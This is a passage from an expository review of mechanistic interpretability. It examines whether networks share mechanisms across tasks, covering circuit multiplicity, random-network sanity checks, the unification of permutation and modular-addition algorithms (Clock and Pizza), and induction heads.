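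As Méloux and colleagues widened the hidden layers from two neurons to five, the median number of readings rose from 38 to 910,000, and the median number of placements from 8 to 3,700. Preferring simple or sparse explanations did not narrow them to one. In a larger network that distinguished handwritten zeros from ones, the last few layers alone contained 3,209 valid circuits.

If each of two tasks has dozens of equally good circuits, a researcher who hopes to find a shared mechanism can choose the pair that overlaps most. But another of their experiments gives some support to searching for joint explanations. When they trained networks of a fixed size on several logic gates at once, the number of explanations fell significantly as the number of gates rose from one to four, then showed no clear change. They had expected this, reasoning that a network with more to do would use its activations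 more efficiently. Studying several behaviours together may therefore leave less room for misreading. However, all but one of these networks were tiny, and nobody has shown whether the same holds in language models.

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* distinguishes two reasons why several explanations can survive the same checks. One is underspecification, where many accounts predict the data equally well, and the remedy is to allow fewer kinds of explanation. The other is overdetermination, where several pathways in the network could each produce the behaviour. This calls for more targeted interventions. A claim of shared mechanism needs both remedies, because a spurious overlap could result from an overly flexible method or from overlooking a second pathway.

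### Features in networks that have learned nothing

The salmon in that paper's title comes from a 2009 study in which researchers put a dead salmon in a brain scanner, showed it photographs of people in social situations, and found brain regions that seemed to respond. They had made so many comparisons without a statistical correction that some were bound to look significant. An untrained network can serve as a similar test in interpretability, since any learned mechanism that a method finds there must be an artefact.

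Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) ran this kind of check on sparse autoencoders in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*. A sparse autoencoder is an auxiliary network that rewrites a model's activations as combinations of a few features from a large dictionary. Those features are natural candidates for building blocks that several behaviours share. Heap and colleagues trained sparse autoencoders on Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters and on random versions of the same models. In some versions they replaced all the weights with random numbers with the same mean and spread. In others they randomised everything except the token embeddings, or used the model as it was before training. As a control, they also fed the trained model a new random vector each time a token appeared, so that no token had a consistent representation.

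Heap and colleagues scored 100 features from each autoencoder. For each feature, they showed another language model some passages that activated the feature and asked for a description. That model then used the description to judge whether the marked words in further passages activated the feature. For the largest model, the scores of the trained and random versions overlapped, while the control was near chance. The difference between trained and random versions was larger in the smallest models.

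The features from random networks were mostly active on one or a few tokens. One of them responded to "Stark" in "Starkville", in the name of a lighting company and in "Tony Stark". Its automatically generated description was about people or entities with authority over something. Anyone who trusted that description would conclude that the network represents an abstract concept, but the examples have only the string "Stark" in common.

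Heap and colleagues could distinguish trained networks from random ones by measuring how widely each feature's activity was spread over different tokens. The spread grew in later layers of the trained models but stayed low in the random ones. They claim only that average scores fail to reveal anything more that sparse autoencoders may find in trained networks. They also cite earlier work on chess, where sparse autoencoders extracted considerably more meaningful structure from trained networks than from random ones.

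Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, randomised the dictionary instead of the network. They trained sparse autoencoders on two language models while keeping part of each autoencoder at or near its random starting values. These restricted versions did almost as well as fully trained ones, scoring 0.87 against 0.90 for interpretability, 0.69 against 0.72 for detecting concepts from a few features, and 0.73 against 0.72 for making targeted edits to the model.

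One version was less random than it may sound, because it let each feature's direction move until its cosine similarity to the starting direction fell to 0.8. The learned component could therefore be up to 0.6 times as long as the whole vector. A separate experiment with artificial data is harder to dismiss. Korznikov and colleagues built activations from 3,200 known features whose frequencies varied widely, as they do in real text. Three of the four autoencoder designs recovered only 7–9% of the features, mainly the most common ones, although their reconstructions accounted for about 71% of the variance. The fourth recovered 43%.

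If the same dictionary feature is active in two tasks, then, it may still not be a unit that the network uses in either.

### Six tests

The following six tests draw on the problem cases and experiments above. No published protocol contains all six. A "domain" here can be a task, a network or a field of science.

1. The researchers specify the shared part before they examine the second domain.
2. Interventions transfer between the domains.
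3. The explanation predicts a new phenomenon.
4. The joint description is shorter than the separate descriptions combined.
5. The same analysis fails on random networks and on matched parts of the real network.
6. The researchers restrict the alignment map in advance.

### Deciding before looking

Specifying the shared part in advance matters because some overlap is bound to occur by chance. If a model has 384 attention heads and two unrelated tasks each use a circuit of 20 heads scattered at random, the circuits will share one head on average, and only about 1 pair in 470 will share five or more. But if each task had 85 equally good circuits, as the XOR network did, a researcher could compare 7,225 pairs and should expect about 15 of them to share at least five heads. A researcher who has to name the shared heads and their jobs after studying only the first task can't choose among pairs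 this way. A team that found an overlap by exploring both tasks can still test it properly on a third.

Restricting the alignment map has a similar purpose. The strictest restriction is to fit the map on one task and apply it unchanged to the other. This prevents researchers from fitting the supposedly shared variable separately to each task, or from choosing variables afterwards that make the co-explanation score look better.

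Linear maps are the usual restriction, but they still leave a lot of freedom. In the network with 16 neurons per layer, the linear maps that Sutter and colleagues used have 120 adjustable numbers per layer. They found that linear maps sometimes gave a higher interchange intervention accuracy than the network's own accuracy on the task, which suggests that even these maps can partly learn the task. But a linear map could miss a mechanism that two tasks share if the network encodes it nonlinearly. Sutter and colleagues see no principled way to settle this trade-off in general, and recommend linear maps where there is independent reason to think the features are linear.

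### Interventions, predictions and controls

If ablating the shared part harms both tasks, that is only weak evidence of unification, since the part may do a different job in each. Patching is more informative. Suppose a team claims that one head carries a landmark's location both when a model names the city and when it names the local language. The team could patch the head's activity from "The Eiffel Tower is in" into a run on "The main language spoken around the Colosseum is". If the head does the same job in both tasks, the answer should shift from Italian towards French. If its two jobs were unrelated, there would be no reason to expect French.

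A failed transfer is harder to interpret. *The Dead Salmons* notes that ablation can leave behaviour unchanged because other pathways compensate, and the same compensation could hide the effect of a patch. The team would need to intervene on those pathways too before concluding that the tasks have separate mechanisms.

A prediction should count as a new phenomenon only if the team didn't use it to build the explanation and the separate accounts don't make it. In the landmark example, the team might look at the model's mistakes. If the model wrongly places a monument in Madrid, the shared-head account predicts that it will tend to name Spanish as the local language. Two separate accounts of cities and languages give no reason to expect matching errors, unless the training data contained them. Poor performance on the same landmarks in both tasks would be weak evidence, since obscure landmarks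 are hard whatever the mechanism. The test with unfamiliar names in Sutter and colleagues' experiment is a weaker test than matching errors, because it extends an explanation to new cases of a behaviour that it already covered.

As a control, researchers should run the whole two-domain analysis on a random network, including the search for a shared part. If the method finds a shared mechanism there too, finding one in the trained model is not good evidence that the tasks share it. *The Dead Salmons* also lists milder controls, such as randomising a single block of layers or using a partly trained version of the model, which help to show what the result depends on. The paper calls it a low bar to correct salmon-like errors, in which a method finds explanations even in random networks. Comparison with a random network can show that training produced an effect without showing that two tasks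 share the mechanism behind it.

Ablating matched components as a control helps answer that second question. Suppose that ablating the proposed shared head lowers accuracy by 30 percentage points on both tasks. This would be strong evidence if ablating similar heads in the same layer made no difference, but much weaker evidence if ablating any one of them lowered accuracy by 25 points. The comparison heads should be about as active as the proposed one and matter about as much to unrelated tasks. Otherwise, the proposed head may just be one that matters for every task.

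### Counting the bits

The description-length test is the easiest to put into numbers. Take the model with 384 heads again, with one circuit of 20 heads for each of two tasks. To name a circuit, we have to pick out one set of 20 heads from all the possible sets, which takes

$$\log_2 \binom{384}{20} \approx 110 \text{ bits}$$

so naming the two circuits separately takes about 220 bits. Now suppose that they share a core of 16 heads and that each has four extra heads of its own. We can name the core once and then choose each set of four from the remaining 368 heads:

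$$\log_2 \binom{384}{16} + 2\log_2 \binom{368}{4} \approx 92.7 + 59.0 \approx 152 \text{ bits}$$

The joint description saves about 68 bits, less the roughly 4 bits needed to state how many heads the circuits share. If they shared five heads, the saving before that deduction would be only 8 bits. If they shared one, it would be zero, as it should be, since we would expect one shared head by chance.

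This calculation counts location, not function. It uses the heads' positions in the network and ignores what they do. Suppose that describing one head's job in one task takes 30 bits, a figure chosen only for illustration. Two separate accounts then have 40 jobs to describe. If the 16 core heads do the same jobs in both tasks, a joint account has only 24. But the core heads might instead do one job in the first task and an unrelated job in the second:

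| Account | Location | Jobs | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two separate accounts | 220 bits | 1,200 bits | 1,420 bits |
| Shared heads, same jobs | 152 bits | 720 bits | 872 bits |
| Shared heads, different jobs | 152 bits | 1,200 bits | 1,352 bits |

The last account is still 68 bits shorter than the first, even though the two tasks share no computation. A team that reported only the overlap in heads couldn't tell which of the last two rows described its case. Most of the possible saving comes from the descriptions of the jobs, and researchers have no standard way to measure the length of those descriptions.

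Description length also depends on the language used. Ayonrinde and Jaburi measure it relative to a background theory, and if that theory already has a word for "the master mechanism", using the word adds almost nothing to the length. To prevent this, researchers could agree on a vocabulary beforehand and count the definition of any new term toward the length of the account that introduces it. They should also count the alignment map, because a flexible map with thousands of fitted numbers could easily take more bits to state than the 68 that the shared core saves.

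Finally, the shorter account has to fit the network about as well as the longer one. If treating two circuits as sharing a common core makes the predictions worse by 0.1 bits on each of 1,000 test prompts, the loss is 100 bits, which is more than the whole saving in location. The formula for being hard to vary also weighs accuracy against complexity. Compact proofs, which turn an explanation into a guarantee of the network's accuracy, offer a stricter way to weigh the two.

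## Can rival accounts of the same small network be unified?

For small networks that combine permutations, Chughtai, Chan and Nanda (2023) described an algorithm that multiplies matrices, whereas Stander, Yu and colleagues (2024) described one that sorts permutations into sets. Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2024), in *Towards a Unified and Verified Understanding of Group-Operation Networks*, proposed an account that covers both and tested it with compact proofs. Researchers have also proposed rival algorithms for networks that do modular (clock) arithmetic, and then tried to reconcile them.

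### Two accounts of multiplying permutations

There are 120 ways to rearrange five objects, called permutations. Doing one permutation and then another has the same effect as a single permutation, called their product. A set whose elements combine in this way, subject to a few rules, is a group. The network receives two permutations $x$ and $y$ and has to output the product $x \star y$, which means doing $y$ first and then $x$. There are 14,400 possible pairs.

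Both teams used a network with one hidden layer. Each neuron $i$ has a weight $w_l^i(x)$ for every possible first input, a weight $w_r^i(y)$ for every second input and a weight $w_u^i(z)$ for every candidate answer. The score of candidate $z$ is

$$f(z|x,y) = w_b(z) + \sum_i w_u^i(z)\,\text{ReLU}[w_l^i(x) + w_r^i(y)]$$

where $w_b(z)$ is a fixed adjustment for each candidate and ReLU is a function that leaves positive numbers alone and turns negative ones into zero. The network's answer is the candidate with the highest score.

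Chughtai and colleagues explained these networks with representations. A representation assigns a matrix to every permutation, so that multiplying the matrices of two permutations gives the matrix of their product. It is irreducible if it can't be broken into smaller ones. They noticed that each neuron's weights are combinations of the entries of one irreducible representation. They proposed that the network turns $x$ and $y$ into matrices, multiplies them, and compares the result with the matrix of each candidate answer. But the network can only add weights and apply ReLU, and they didn't explain how it multiplies matrices with those operations.

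Stander and colleagues explained the same kind of network with cosets. The permutations that leave position 1 alone form a subgroup, a smaller group within the full group. The permutations that send position 1 to position 4 form a coset, a shifted copy of that subgroup. They found that each neuron's input weights are nearly constant across cosets. A neuron is silent when the product belongs to a certain set, typically the permutations that send one particular position to another. Otherwise it fires and favours candidates outside the set. Combining enough neurons leaves only one answer. This account doesn't specify how large the weights should be, and many weights that fit it would give wrong answers.

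### Vectors that the permutations shuffle

Wu and colleagues looked at which combinations of matrix entries the neurons use. They found a finite set of vectors that the representation's matrices permute, which they called a ρ-set after the usual symbol for a representation. The main example is the four-dimensional standard representation, whose smallest ρ-set has five evenly spaced vectors, one for each position.

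An object starts in some position, $y$ moves it to a middle position, and $x$ moves it to a final one. The circuit assigns a number to each of the five middle positions, for example 2, 1, 0, −1 and −2. It has 25 neurons, one for each pair of starting and final positions. The neuron for "1 to 4" takes the number of the middle position that $x$ moves to 4 and subtracts the number of the middle position that $y$ moves 1 to. If the difference is positive, the neuron fires and lowers the score of every candidate that sends 1 to 4, relative to the others.

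If the product sends 1 to 4, the two middle positions are the same, so the difference is zero and the neuron does not fire. So none of the five neurons that could count against the correct answer fires. For a wrong candidate, the five differences add up to zero, because each of the five numbers is added once and subtracted once. The differences can't all be zero if the five numbers are different, so at least one is positive and the wrong candidate scores lower than the correct answer.

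Both earlier observations follow from this. The neuron for "1 to 4" is inactive on the coset that Stander and colleagues described, and its weights are combinations of entries of the standard representation. The step that Chughtai and colleagues left open is a subtraction followed by a threshold. Real networks contain several such circuits, for different representations, and add their scores.

### Turning an explanation into a proof

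*Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (Gross, Agrawal and colleagues, 2024) introduced the method that Wu and colleagues used. The aim is to guarantee that a network is right on at least some percentage of its inputs. Trying every input gives the exact percentage, but this takes a lot of computation and is impossible for large networks. An explanation of the network should allow a shortcut, and we can judge the explanation by how much computation it saves and how close the guarantee is to the true accuracy.

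Gross and colleagues used explanations of 151 small transformers to prove lower bounds on their accuracy. The transformers return the largest of four numbers between 0 and 63 by attending most to the largest number and copying it. Testing all 16.8 million possible inputs gave an accuracy of 99.9%. A proof that used part of the explanation guaranteed 95.3% with about four million times less computation. A proof that used more of it took sixteen times less computation again but guaranteed only 70.2%. The guarantee weakens because a proof has to assume that everything the explanation leaves out combines in the worst possible way. Small unexplained errors in several parts of a network can therefore make the guarantee worthless, even if they hardly matter in practice.

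For permutations, the proof has four steps:

1. Use the explanation to build an idealised network that follows it exactly.
2. Find the idealised network's margin, which is how far the correct answer's score exceeds the best wrong one.
3. Calculate from the weights how far the real network's scores could be from the idealised ones.
4. Count the input pairs for which the margin is larger than this distance. The real network must be right on all of them.

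Most of the work that the ρ-set account avoids is in the second step. In the idealised network, a candidate's score depends only on how it differs from the correct answer (formally, on $x^{-1} \star z \star y^{-1}$). The margin is therefore the same for all 14,400 pairs, so checking one pair is enough.

The checking program has to return a valid lower bound whatever explanation it receives, so a bad explanation leads to a weak bound or a slow proof. This is a much harder test than fitting a flexible alignment map, which can match an algorithm to a network that has learned nothing.

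### Results on 100 networks

Wu and colleagues trained 100 networks on the permutations of five objects. The ρ-set account guaranteed an average accuracy of 50.4%, while the coset account guaranteed 0% for every network. Trying every input gave 100% but took 2.20 seconds on average, compared with 0.75 seconds for the ρ-set proof.

The 50.4% is an average over roughly half the networks, where the bound was near 100%, and the rest, where it was 0%. Wu and colleagues inspected the networks and found two kinds of departure from the account. In some networks, the neurons of a circuit don't share one set of numbers for the middle positions, so the differences no longer have to cancel. In others, some pairings of start and finish are missing. The 55% of networks in which they found neither departure had an average bound of 91.7%. Since 55% of 91.7% is 50.4%, the other 45% contributed almost nothing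 to the average.

Wu and colleagues worked out what to exclude by investigating networks with poor bounds, so the 91.7% isn't an independent test. But the exclusions aren't arbitrary, because both departures break a specific step of the argument. Networks without a shared set of numbers also had higher loss and larger weights, which suggests that training had reached an inferior solution.

The comparison may be unfair to the coset account. Stander and colleagues didn't specify it in enough detail for a proof, so Wu and colleagues had to assume the worst about everything it left open. Wu and colleagues also trained networks without the adjustment $w_b$, which the coset account doesn't mention, and still got no useful bound. They acknowledge that some of their assumptions may have been harsher than necessary, and that turning an informal explanation into a proof is itself informal. The 0% bound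 therefore shows that this proof couldn't derive a guarantee from the coset account, but it doesn't refute the account.

The usual alternative, intervention, was less informative here. Stander and colleagues had supported their account with several interventions. For example, reversing the sign of one input's weights destroyed accuracy, but reversing the sign of both inputs' weights didn't. Wu and colleagues repeated these interventions on networks that add numbers modulo 53. Because 53 is prime, that group has only trivial subgroups, so the networks can't be using the coset algorithm. The interventions still had effects in the same direction. Reversing the sign for one input reduced accuracy to 0%, and reversing it for both left accuracy at 99.7%.

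### More than a conjunction

For part of what it covers, the ρ-set account only combines the two earlier accounts. Wu and colleagues proved that a neuron's weights for one input have the ρ-set form if and only if they are constant on cosets and come from a single irreducible representation. The unifying account therefore adds nothing new when each set of input weights is considered separately.

The later account adds relations between weights. Within a neuron, the matrix describing the output weights is proportional to the product of the two matrices describing the input weights. Across the neurons of a circuit, the numbers attached to the middle positions are the same, and every pairing of start and finish occurs with equal total strength. The proof depends on these relations, but neither earlier account gives a reason to expect them. If we know the weights of a few neurons in a circuit,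 we can predict a lot about the others, which is the kind of dependence that co-explanation measures.

The account also explains a result that had puzzled Chughtai and colleagues. Permutations of five objects have two four-dimensional irreducible representations, the standard one and a variant that reverses the sign of the matrix for every odd permutation (one made of an odd number of swaps). Networks learn the standard one much more often, although both have the same dimension. Because of the sign reversal, the variant's smallest ρ-set must include the negative of each of its vectors, so it has ten vectors instead of five. A complete circuit has one neuron for every ordered pair of vectors, so the standard representation needs 25 neurons and the variant needs 100.

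Wu and colleagues found that this ordering holds for the other representations too. Networks learn those with small ρ-sets more often, regardless of dimension. One five-dimensional representation has a ρ-set of only six vectors, so it needs 36 neurons, and networks learn it more often than the four-dimensional variant. The frequencies were already published, so this wasn't a prediction, but Wu and colleagues derived the circuits from the weights of trained networks without needing the frequencies.

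The ρ-set account is more specific than the two properties that the earlier teams reported, but it holds in only about half of the 100 networks, while all of them have both properties. Someone who cared mostly about scope could reasonably prefer the two looser observations.

Ayonrinde and Jaburi (Jaburi also worked on the ρ-set account) present compact proofs as a test of accuracy and simplicity. Unification isn't part of the score. It helped here because the relations between neurons shortened the proof, but with a proof about one network, an explanation doesn't score higher if its mechanism also appears in other networks. It is also unclear how far the method will scale. According to *Interactions Between Crosscoder Features* (2026), the main obstacle for larger models is that researchers have so far written such proofs by hand.

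### The Clock and the Pizza

Addition on a clock face is also a group operation. Three hours after 10 o'clock it is 1 o'clock, because 10 + 3 = 13 and we subtract 12. In general, addition modulo $p$ keeps only the remainder after division by $p$. In 2023, Neel Nanda and colleagues described how a small transformer does this, using an algorithm later called the Clock. In *The Clock and the Pizza* (2023), Zhong, Liu and colleagues found networks that seemed to use a different algorithm.

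Both algorithms start by placing each number $a$ on a circle at the angle $\theta_a = 2\pi k a/p$, where the frequency $k$ is a whole number that determines how the numbers are spaced. On a clock face, with $p = 12$ and $k = 1$, 10 is at 300° and 3 is at 90°. The Clock adds the angles to get 390°, which is the same direction as 30°, the position of 1. To add angles using coordinates, the network must multiply the coordinates of one input by those of the other, and Zhong and colleagues attributed this multiplication to attention.

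The Pizza algorithm instead takes the point halfway between the two inputs, which is inside the circle. For 10 and 3, this point is 0.26 of the way from the centre to the edge, in the direction 15°. For 6 and 7, which also sum to 1, it is 0.97 of the way out in the opposite direction, 195°. The midpoints of all pairs that sum to 1 lie on this line through the centre, and every other sum has its own line. The network therefore has to determine which line the midpoint is on, which is like finding the pair of opposite pizza slices that contains it. An absolute value is enough for this, and ReLU can easily produce one.

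The Pizza fails for numbers on opposite sides of the clock. The midpoint of 1 and 7 is the centre, and so is the midpoint of 2 and 8, although their sums are different. This shows in the scores that the two algorithms give to a candidate $c$:

$$\text{Clock: } \cos(\theta_a + \theta_b - \theta_c) \qquad \text{Pizza: } \left|\cos\frac{\theta_a - \theta_b}{2}\right| \cos(\theta_a + \theta_b - \theta_c)$$

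The extra factor in the Pizza's score depends on the difference between the inputs and shrinks to zero when they are opposite each other on the circle. Networks compensate by using several circles with different frequencies, since numbers that are opposite on one circle usually aren't on another. When Zhong and colleagues kept only one circle in a Pizza network that added modulo 59, it got 32.8% of sums right, compared with 91.4% with three circles.

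Zhong and colleagues used the extra factor to tell the algorithms apart. Their main measure, distance irrelevance, is low if the correct answer's score depends mostly on the difference between the inputs, and close to 1 if the difference hardly matters. A network with constant attention, which gives every position the same weight, scored 0.17. An otherwise similar network that could learn where to attend scored 0.85. They classified the first as a Pizza and the second as a Clock, and concluded that small changes in a network's design can lead to qualitatively different algorithms, which seemed to be evidence against universality.

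### An approximate Chinese Remainder Theorem

McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues (2025), in *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks*, argued that the two algorithms are versions of a single, more abstract algorithm. They modelled it on the Chinese Remainder Theorem, a result about recovering a number from its remainders. If a number below 91 leaves remainder 3 when divided by 7 and remainder 10 when divided by 13, it must be 10. Each remainder places the number in a coset, the set of numbers that share that remainder, and only one number below 91 is in both cosets.

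This requires a modulus that splits into suitable factors, such as 91 = 7 × 13. Networks learn addition just as well when the modulus is prime, so McCracken and colleagues relaxed the idea of a coset. Take a neuron whose weights follow a cosine wave with frequency 11. Modulo 66, numbers that differ by 6 land on the same point of the wave, because 11 × 6 = 66. These numbers form a coset, and the neuron responds identically to all of them. Modulo 67, numbers that differ by 6 land 1/67 of a turn apart, so the neuron responds to them almost identically. McCracken and colleagues call a run of such numbers an approximate coset.

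In their abstract algorithm, neurons of each frequency pick out approximate cosets that contain the answer, and adding up the evidence from several frequencies leaves the answer with the highest score. They proved that a modest number of frequencies is enough. Suppose a network chooses $m$ frequencies at random, and its score for each candidate is the sum of the corresponding Clock formulas. With probability at least $\rho$, the correct answer beats every wrong one by more than a fraction $\delta$ of the maximum score if

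$$m > \frac{2\ln n - 2\ln(2 - 2\rho)}{\ln(\pi/\delta) - 1}$$

where $n$ is the modulus. For $\rho = 0.9$ and $\delta = 0.1$, five frequencies are enough for $n = 59$, and nine are enough for $n = 5{,}900$. The requirement grows with the logarithm of the modulus.

When McCracken and colleagues trained networks with many different moduli, the number of frequencies did grow roughly logarithmically in Clock networks, Pizza networks and networks without attention. They could also replace each first-layer neuron with a fitted wave without losing accuracy across a wide range of training conditions. But networks with one hidden layer and no learned embedding (a table that turns each input number into a vector) use every available frequency, or 29 for a modulus of 59. Adding a layer or a learned embedding sharply reduces the number, and McCracken and colleagues say they don't know why.

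### Back to the original networks

In December 2025, much of the same team challenged the distinction more directly in *On the Geometry and Topology of Representations* (Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues, 2025). They downloaded a Clock and a Pizza that Zhong and colleagues had trained, grouped the neurons in the first layer after attention by frequency, and studied each group as a whole.

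Before ReLU, a neuron in this layer computes roughly $\cos(\theta_a + \phi_L) + \cos(\theta_b + \phi_R)$, where the phases $\phi_L$ and $\phi_R$ are fixed for each neuron. If the two phases are equal, we can rewrite this as

$$(\cos\theta_a + \cos\theta_b)\cos\phi - (\sin\theta_a + \sin\theta_b)\sin\phi$$

All the neurons in the group then depend on the inputs through the same two sums, which are twice the coordinates of the Pizza's midpoint. When plotted for every pair of inputs, these sums fill a disc. If the phases are unrelated, the neurons depend on four numbers, the sine and cosine of each angle, and the plot is a torus, the surface of a doughnut.

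In the neuron groups examined, two components accounted for more than 99% of the variance in the Clock, in the Pizza, and in a network without attention that adds the two embeddings. In a network that places the embeddings side by side (MLP-Concat), four components each accounted for about 25%.

But the 99% figure doesn't distinguish between the algorithms, because a real Clock would also use two components, the sine and cosine of the summed angle. The shape of the representation does distinguish them. A Clock should place all pairs with the same sum at the same point on a circle, whereas the Pizza spreads them along a line across the disc. Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues found the disc in both networks. In both, the neurons also fired most strongly when the two inputs were close together, a pattern that Zhong and colleagues had associated with the Pizza.

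They then compared 703 trained networks by recording which pair of inputs activated each neuron most. Networks with constant and learned attention gave very similar distributions, about 0.02 apart on a standard statistical measure. The distributions for networks that add embeddings were about 0.1 from either. All of these differences were statistically significant, so it is fairer to call the networks nearly the same than identical.

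### Can one kind of neuron produce both scores?

The networks' outputs still differ substantially despite their similar first layers, with a distance irrelevance of 0.85 versus 0.17. Both sets of measurements could be correct, because *The Clock and the Pizza* classifies networks mainly by their final scores, while the reanalysis looks at an earlier stage.

The phases may explain how one kind of neuron could produce either output. Wu and colleagues describe a 2024 calculation by Chun Hei Yip and colleagues in which each neuron's two phases are equal and the phases of different neurons are spread evenly around the circle. With suitable output weights, the total score is proportional to the Pizza formula, including the factor that depends on the difference between the inputs. Suppose instead that $\phi_L$ and $\phi_R$ vary independently and the output weight for $c$ is $\cos(\theta_c + \phi_L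 + \phi_R)$. In the average over all neurons, we can shift $\phi_L$ by $\theta_a$ and $\phi_R$ by $\theta_b$. The ReLU term then no longer depends on the inputs, and the score is proportional to $\cos(\theta_a + \theta_b - \theta_c)$. This is the Clock formula, although no part of the network has multiplied the inputs.

The permutation circuit works the same way. Its 25 neurons cover every pairing of start and finish, just as independent phases cover every pairing of $\phi_L$ and $\phi_R$, so in both cases the score depends only on how the candidate differs from the correct answer. This account fits the observation by Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues that MLP-Concat, whose phases are unrelated, shows almost no dependence on the difference between the inputs. It doesn't explain the original Clock network, whose phases mostly match.

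A high distance irrelevance is therefore weak evidence for the Clock as a mechanism. *Grokking Can Be Steered* (2026) reports values of 0.976 to 0.990 for networks that add modulo 31, under every learning rule tested for this task. It also finds that Clock and Pizza scores overlap so much that terms for one explain 81% of the variance in the other, so a good fit to either formula is weak evidence for it. Adding Pizza terms to the Clock terms improved the fit by at most 0.12 percentage points in the trained networks, compared with 19 points for artificial Pizza scores. The trained networks clearly produce Clock-like outputs, but this doesn't show whether they add angles by multiplication or average over independent phases.

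### Is the unity cheap?

All of these networks compute the same function, so it might seem unsurprising that one description fits them. "The network combines periodic evidence until only the right answer is left" would fit almost any network that uses waves to add correctly, so a unification that offered only this description would be relabelling.

However, networks that compute the same function don't have to share a mechanism. *Latent Algorithmic Structure Precedes Grokking* (2026) proves that three different idealised networks, built from cosine waves, square waves or a mixture of the two, all reach perfect accuracy on modular addition as they get wider. In *Same behavior, different mechanism*, He, Wu and colleagues (2026) trained 30 recurrent networks to track whether a sequence contained an odd or even number of ones. All 30 were 100% accurate, but the smallest set of hidden units that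 carried the answer had two units in ten networks, three in nineteen and four in one. Sets of different sizes could still implement the same algorithm, but they show that perfect accuracy doesn't determine how a network carries the answer. Evidence that networks share an intermediate step is therefore informative, provided the step could have been different.

Some of the claims about modular addition meet this condition better than others:

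| Claim | What would count against it | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Neurons fire on approximate cosets | Almost nothing, once we know that the neurons follow waves | Follows from the definitions |
| Each first-layer neuron follows one frequency | Neurons that mix several frequencies | Holds for most neurons, and better in wider networks |
| The number of frequencies grows with the logarithm of the modulus | Growth in proportion to the modulus | Holds except in one-layer networks without learned embeddings |
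| Attention multiplies the inputs to add their angles | A disc after attention instead of a circle | Contradicted in the Clock network that Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues reanalysed |
| The first layer contains a torus or a flattened version of one | A circle of summed angles | Fits all four designs they studied |

The first claim, which gives the approximate Chinese Remainder Theorem its name, is the weakest. The positive part of any cosine wave is a run of neighbouring points, so a neuron that follows such a wave must fire on an approximate coset. The definition also limits the length of the run so loosely that the set of all numbers qualifies. Kitcher would probably have said that the pattern isn't stringent enough. The claims about frequencies and phases are more informative, and would be just as informative without the name.

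The last claim is a borderline case. Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues include MLP-Concat because the disc is a linear projection of the torus. But the torus is the two embedded inputs placed side by side, so any linear combination of them is a projection of it. The claim does rule out multiplication before the first layer of neurons, which the Clock requires. It unifies the networks in that none of them seems to do this, but they still differ in how they arrange their phases.

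McCracken and colleagues also want to connect modular addition with permutations. They argue that their account covers the coset circuits of Stander and colleagues, since exact cosets count as approximate ones. They conjecture that networks use approximate cosets for every group, but they had not tested groups between modular addition and permutations. They also say the coset findings refute Chughtai and colleagues, although Wu and colleagues had found that both descriptions were correct about individual neurons.

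Irreducible representations provide a tighter connection. For modular addition, they are the frequencies, so "one frequency per neuron" and "one irreducible representation per neuron" are the same statement about different groups. He, Wang and colleagues (2026) proved in *Neural Networks Provably Learn Spectral Representations for Group Composition* that, for any finite group, training leaves each neuron with a single irreducible representation (along with its complex conjugate, where that is different), with probability 1 over the random starting weights. The matrices that describe the neuron's weights become rank one, the lowest rank a nonzero matrix can have, and the output matrix becomes proportional to the product of the two input matrices. Wu and colleagues had observed these last two properties in trained networks.

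The theorem assumes a network that squares its inputs instead of applying ReLU, is trained on every possible pair and follows an idealised version of the training process. Its conclusions don't include the finite sets of vectors that make the permutation circuits work. *Sequential Group Composition* (2026) credits Wu and colleagues with unifying the two accounts. It also analyses how representations emerge during training on longer sequences of group elements.

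Even a complete theory of this kind might explain what networks have in common without predicting every detail of a particular one. *Math for AI safety* (2026) points out that the representations a network learns still vary with its random initialization, and that researchers find out which ones it has learned only after training it. The neuron counts of Wu and colleagues help explain which representations are common across many networks, but not why one network learned the variant that needs more neurons and another didn't.

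## Do language models use the same parts for different tasks?

Language models use some of the same parts for different tasks. But researchers have more often shown that two tasks share attention heads or neurons than that the shared parts do the same job in both. The best-known reusable part is the induction head.

### How an induction head continues a pattern

Suppose that a story mentions the Dursleys, that the model splits this name into the tokens "Durs" and "leys", and that "Durs" has just appeared again. Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022), in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*, explain how two attention heads in different layers complete the name:

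1. A head in an earlier layer copies information about each token to the position after it. The position of the first "leys" now holds a record that "Durs" came just before.
2. At the second "Durs", the induction head looks for earlier positions with a record of "Durs" and finds the first "leys".
3. The induction head copies the token at that position, which makes "leys" more likely to come next.

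These steps work for any two tokens, even in a random sequence. They normally need at least two layers, because the induction head uses the earlier head's output.

Olsson and colleagues defined induction heads by their behaviour on repeated random sequences, not by this mechanism. They saw evidence that some heads in GPT-2 get the same result by a different mechanism, in which the earlier head copies the position number of the previous "Durs" and the induction head moves that number forward by one. So the name "induction head" seems to cover two mechanisms.

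### Do induction heads explain in-context learning?

Models predict later tokens in a text better than earlier ones because they have more context. Olsson and colleagues called this in-context learning and measured it by comparing a model's prediction error on the 50th and 500th tokens. They proposed that induction heads might account for most in-context learning in models of any size.

"In-context Learning and Induction Heads" followed 34 language models through training. In models with more than one layer, in-context learning jumped from under 0.15 nats (a unit of prediction error) to about 0.4 early in training, and induction heads formed at the same time. The models got better at finishing "Dursleys" but worse at predicting the first "Mrs Potter" in a text where "Mrs" had until then come before "Dursley". Induction heads account for both changes because they predict that whatever followed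 a token earlier in the text will follow it again.

They then changed the architecture so that a head could match on the previous token without help from an earlier head. One-layer models, which hadn't shown the jump before, now did. In small attention-only models, removing the induction heads eliminated almost all in-context learning. But they didn't run this test on their largest models, and rated the evidence there as correlational.

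Some induction heads in a model with 13 billion parameters also matched more abstract patterns. One attended to the matching words in an English sentence while the model processed its French and German translations. Another matched lines such as "June lion: 0" and "gray pineapple: 3" by category, where the number depends on whether the line pairs a month or a colour with an animal or a fruit. It put about 65% of its attention on earlier lines of the same category as the current one.

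These heads also repeat random sequences, so the same parts contribute to several behaviours. It is less clear whether they do the same job in each. The job is the same if we describe it as finding something similar earlier in the text and copying what followed, but Olsson and colleagues couldn't work out how heads in such large models recognise abstract similarity.

### Function-vector heads

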